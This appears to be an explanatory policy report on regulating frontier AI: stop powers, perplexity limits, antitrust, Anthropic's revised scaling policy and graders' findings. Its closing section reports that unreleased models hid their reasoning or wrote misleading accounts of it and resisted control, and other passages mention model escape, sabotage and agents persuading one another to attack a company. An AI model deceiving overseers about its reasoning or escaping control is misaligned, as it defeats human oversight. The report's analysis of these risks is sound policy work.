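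The Institute for Security and Technology also questions the framework's reliance on a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

A committee of the UK House of Commons has also proposed a power to stop a model. The argument for it is that a company shouldn't decide alone what happens to its model after a failed test. More than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, made a similar argument in a September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

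Governments have conflicting interests too. An agency that wants a powerful model for its own cyber operations may judge the risks of a rival country's progress differently from the risks at home. Officials could also use a loosely worded power against a company whose politics they dislike. A published capability threshold would guard against this better than a general power to stop "risky" models, because a court could check whether the model had crossed it. However, a government may need to act in an emergency that no threshold covers. For example, nobody had a threshold for AI agents persuading one another to attack another company before it happened. A short emergency power would let the government respond, and it would lapse unless officials could justify it to a judge.

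The draft Senate bill would override state laws, which would spare companies from following different rules in each state. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would accept a federal override only if the federal rules were at least as strict. It would be hard to judge whether a law met that condition if it had a stronger power to block models but weaker duties to disclose information.

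### Measuring how far AI exceeds people

A waiting period for a "much stronger" model requires a general measure of strength. So does a plan that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

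To calculate it, testers show the model a passage one token at a time and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing at random among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

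Perplexity is an attractive measure because it falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in efficiently used training compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase would lower a model's perplexity from 8 to about 6.4. Developers can therefore estimate a large model's perplexity from smaller models and apply a limit before they train it. Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects efficiency gains in pretraining.

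Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't show how far the model exceeds people at useful work. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far below human level at most jobs. A limit at human perplexity would have stopped AI development years ago. Any later limit would have to allow models to predict text better than people do, and nobody has shown which abilities emerge at which perplexity.

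Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A company could easily game a perplexity measure, for example by mixing a model's predictions with 20% random noise. The probability of each correct token would fall by about a fifth, so perplexity would rise by about a quarter, from 6.4 back to 8. On paper, this would cancel the whole benefit of ten times the compute. But the model's first choice for the next token would almost always stay the same, and the company could remove the noise whenever it liked. Inspectors with access to the model could catch this trick, but a company could find subtler ones.

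The point about reinforcement learning is more serious, because such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company near a perplexity limit would therefore have a strong reason to use more of it, and the limit could steer the industry towards the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in August.

Perplexity might still be useful as an early alarm. If a company expected a training run to improve perplexity by a large amount, it would have to notify a regulator and plan more tests, as it does with compute under the EU's law. Tests of the finished model's capabilities would then determine whether it needed stronger safeguards. A limit based on several measures would be harder to game than one based on perplexity alone, but companies would have to agree on how to weigh them. A model could also be dangerous in one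 field while its average score stayed low.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. It has some merit, because Anthropic already has safety teams, risk reports and embedded evaluators, and a new competitor would have to pay for all of them before its first release. Companies that publish model weights would have the most trouble with rules that assume a developer can monitor its users.

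Several features of the plans count against the charge of regulatory capture. Revenue and spending thresholds exempt most small companies, and a speed limit on the strongest models would slow the leading companies first, including Anthropic. Consumer groups that gain nothing from Anthropic's market share have asked for rules at least as strict. Who writes the technical standards is a better test of capture. Microsoft says governments should build on practices already emerging in the industry while keeping authority over the requirements. If regulators simply adopted the leading companies' thresholds, the law would bind all other companies to the leaders' judgments.

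Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise among AI companies to hold back stronger models can look like such an agreement. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, but Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

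Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That guidance could identify which forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Two companies can share a method for testing biological knowledge without restricting what either sells. Agreeing on when to release their next models or how capable to make them comes much closer to what the law forbids, and OpenAI's proposed limits would be an agreement of this kind. If Congress or a regulator set the limits instead, each company would be following a legal requirement rather than an agreement with its competitors.

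## Whether companies keep to their thresholds

Few of these proposals are law yet, so companies can rewrite their own thresholds, and several have. Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. GovAI explains that the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without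 equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, which the old policy would have required at higher capability levels, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors fell behind. It now starts with weaker ones and commits to stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

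Two new documents partly make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". In April 2026, Anthropic reported meeting two of them, including launching its research projects on stronger security. Risk reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. They also cover some models that the public can't use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report described an unreleased model that staff used heavily for coding and other work.

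Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

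Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which its tests could no longer show that a model was safe but did not show that it was dangerous either. Such inconclusive results would persuade few outsiders to change course.

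Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy created bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protection against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting delays with much the same effect. The company would therefore have had a strong reason to conclude that its models were still below the threshold.

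That is a problem, but it also shows that the old promise would have affected Anthropic's decisions. Karnofsky credits the earlier policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, because it gave many busy teams a shared requirement. The requirement worked when it was difficult but achievable. Teams worked less urgently on the next level because its goals seemed far out of reach.

Some critics think Anthropic broke a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted there was probably some truth in this, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A third objection was that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

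GovAI's analysts were negative at first but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also suggested commitments that would place little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. The collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out, since neither would put it far behind a competitor.

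GovAI also thought that if Anthropic believed no company could solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder. In June 2026 its chief executive called for binding rules and wrote that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

### How five small contributions make a large risk

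The marginal-risk argument, that one company's weak safeguards add little risk when other companies' safeguards are also weak, can be true for every company even when the total risk is high. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help with an attack, and a determined attacker has a 60% chance of getting past any one company's safeguards. Stronger safeguards would cut that chance to 5%. If the attacker tries all five models and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting help from at least one is about 99%. It falls to about 98% if one company strengthens its safeguards, and to about 23% if all five do.

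| Companies with strong safeguards | Chance that at least one model helps |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| One | 97.6% |
| Four | 67.4% |
| All five | 22.6% |

The first company to act lowers the chance by only 1.4 percentage points, while the fifth lowers it by 45. The first company can therefore truthfully say that its own weak safeguards add very little to the chance. But each company's safeguards matter more once the others have theirs, so a promise to match competitors is more useful than it looks. The example also supports regulation, since a law could make all five companies act at once.

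A competitor's carelessness is a much weaker excuse when the risk is that a model might act against its own developer. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of catastrophic sabotage, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If one company eliminates its own risk, that chance falls to 7.8% even if the others change nothing. The exception is when slowing down would also let the careless competitor build the most powerful models.

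OpenAI's competitor clause fits the first case better than the second. OpenAI may relax its requirements after a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but the least careful developer sets that limit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a separate announcement for that.

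In September 2025, Google DeepMind similarly allowed itself to consider how much risk a release adds to what competitors' models already pose. When several companies measure themselves against one another, a single poorly safeguarded release can lower the standard for all of them.

### What independent graders found missing

The most detailed grading of these policies comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored each of twelve policies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may".

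Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped write G42's framework, but it published its reasons for every score so that readers can check them. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework before the 2026 rewrite.

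Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified yet. Seven scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. On governance it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could close much of the governance gap soon by adopting the risk committees and independent auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. Copying would help less with analysing AI risks, because good methods may not exist yet.

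ZURB, a design company, reports that Guidelight AI Standards did a narrower grading, comparing five companies' published plans for what they would do if a model escaped. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, largely because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The companies may have other plans that they keep private, partly for legal reasons. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague promises, even though graders mark them down.

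Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further than these gradings, because reviewers can examine the reasoning about particular models. In its reviews, for example, METR questioned Anthropic's conclusions about automated research. A critical review can embarrass the company, but it can't stop a release because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still make the final decision.

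### Late tests and missing documents

Most of the documented breaches are small. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to check for the sixfold safety buffer that its policy then required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but outsiders could recognise the late test as a breach only because the policy set a specific deadline instead of promising to test "regularly".

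Other companies did not publish what they had promised. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had agreed at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy but had not done so.

OpenAI missed an expectation, though not a firm promise, that it set in April 2025, when it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to that level. That same month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and divided the work among other units, according to a Russian technology site's report, *OpenAI расформировала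 свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The change could spread responsibility more widely or leave nobody clearly in charge.

Written promises are also an imperfect guide to what a company will do. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards set out in its report. Axios called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

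### Learning from evidence or moving the line

Companies have often changed a rule shortly before or after a model tested it.

| Change | Timing |
|---|---|
| March 2025: Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | It released its first ASL-3 model in May |
| May 2025: Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | It released that model eight days later |
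| August 2025: xAI left out specific capability thresholds that had been in its February draft | Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds in July |
| February 2026: Anthropic dropped its threshold for automating entry-level research | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| May 2026: Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons | It judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new one |

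The timing alone doesn't prove that a company changed a threshold to suit itself. People learn most about a threshold when they have to apply it, so even honest revisions would cluster around new models. Anthropic also published reasons for its changes. For example, its argument for excluding insiders, which is sensible for novices and known weapons, was that large numbers of novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a widely shared jailbreak than through a theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

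But companies that are really learning should sometimes find that a threshold is too lenient, and every change in the table made it easier to go ahead. Some other changes were stricter. Google added thresholds for manipulation and for less severe weapons attacks, and Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. But these additions mostly created new duties and did not make it harder for a model already close to a threshold to stay below it.

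Changes to a company's framework are hardest to attribute to learning when the company doesn't explain them. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed an example figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research. Neither company clearly justified these changes.

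Anthropic's February 2026 change is harder to judge. The company had explained the problems with its old policy at length, and it was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage as if the lower research threshold might apply. But it removed a threshold just as it was becoming unable to say its models were below that threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the whole rewrite as a question of trust for similar reasons.

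Outsiders could more easily tell the two explanations apart if every company that changed a threshold had to report its next model's result under both the old and the new wording. If the model crossed only the old threshold, the company would have to explain why that threshold had been wrong. Companies could still change their thresholds, but everyone would see what each change had allowed.

### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

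A company could make its thresholds harder to adjust by first stating how much risk it will accept, then working out which capabilities would push risk above that level. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended this order in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024).

Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a company's model enables a mass-casualty attack. A simple version of the calculation is:

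Attempts per year × share that gets past safeguards × added chance of success ≤ 0.001

If 20 people a year would seriously try and the safeguards stop 95% of them, one person a year gets through. The model can then be allowed to raise that person's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the safeguards stop 99%, the limit rises to 0.5 points. The calculation gives both a capability threshold and the improvement in safeguards needed for a model that crosses it.

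Nobody knows whether 20 is the right number of attackers. With 2 attackers, the first limit would be 1 percentage point, and with 200 it would be 0.01. A trial also couldn't measure such a small increase, since even the Active Site trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' completion rate. A company that wanted a lenient threshold could easily choose inputs that produced one. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

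Even rough numbers would improve the current policies. A company's choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will tolerate, but outsiders can't see that level unless the company states it. OpenAI already states how severe a harm must be to count. If it also stated a probability, critics could dispute the estimate of 20 attackers and easily see if the company later raised its limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

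### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Some insiders at AI companies doubt that any current safeguards are good enough. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models.

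The article doesn't show how common such views are, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But these views fit other accounts. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic makes a similar collective-action argument, but Marks offers it as a warning.

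OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would reduce misuse by the public, but many safeguards apply only when a company releases a model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders would also find it harder to check a company's judgment because they could not test the model.

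Employees would then be an even more important check. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and it bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In July 2026, however, it stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff access to its unredacted risk reports. The policy now guarantees access to only 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows. The change may prevent leaks, but fewer employees who might object to a decision can now read the full case for it.
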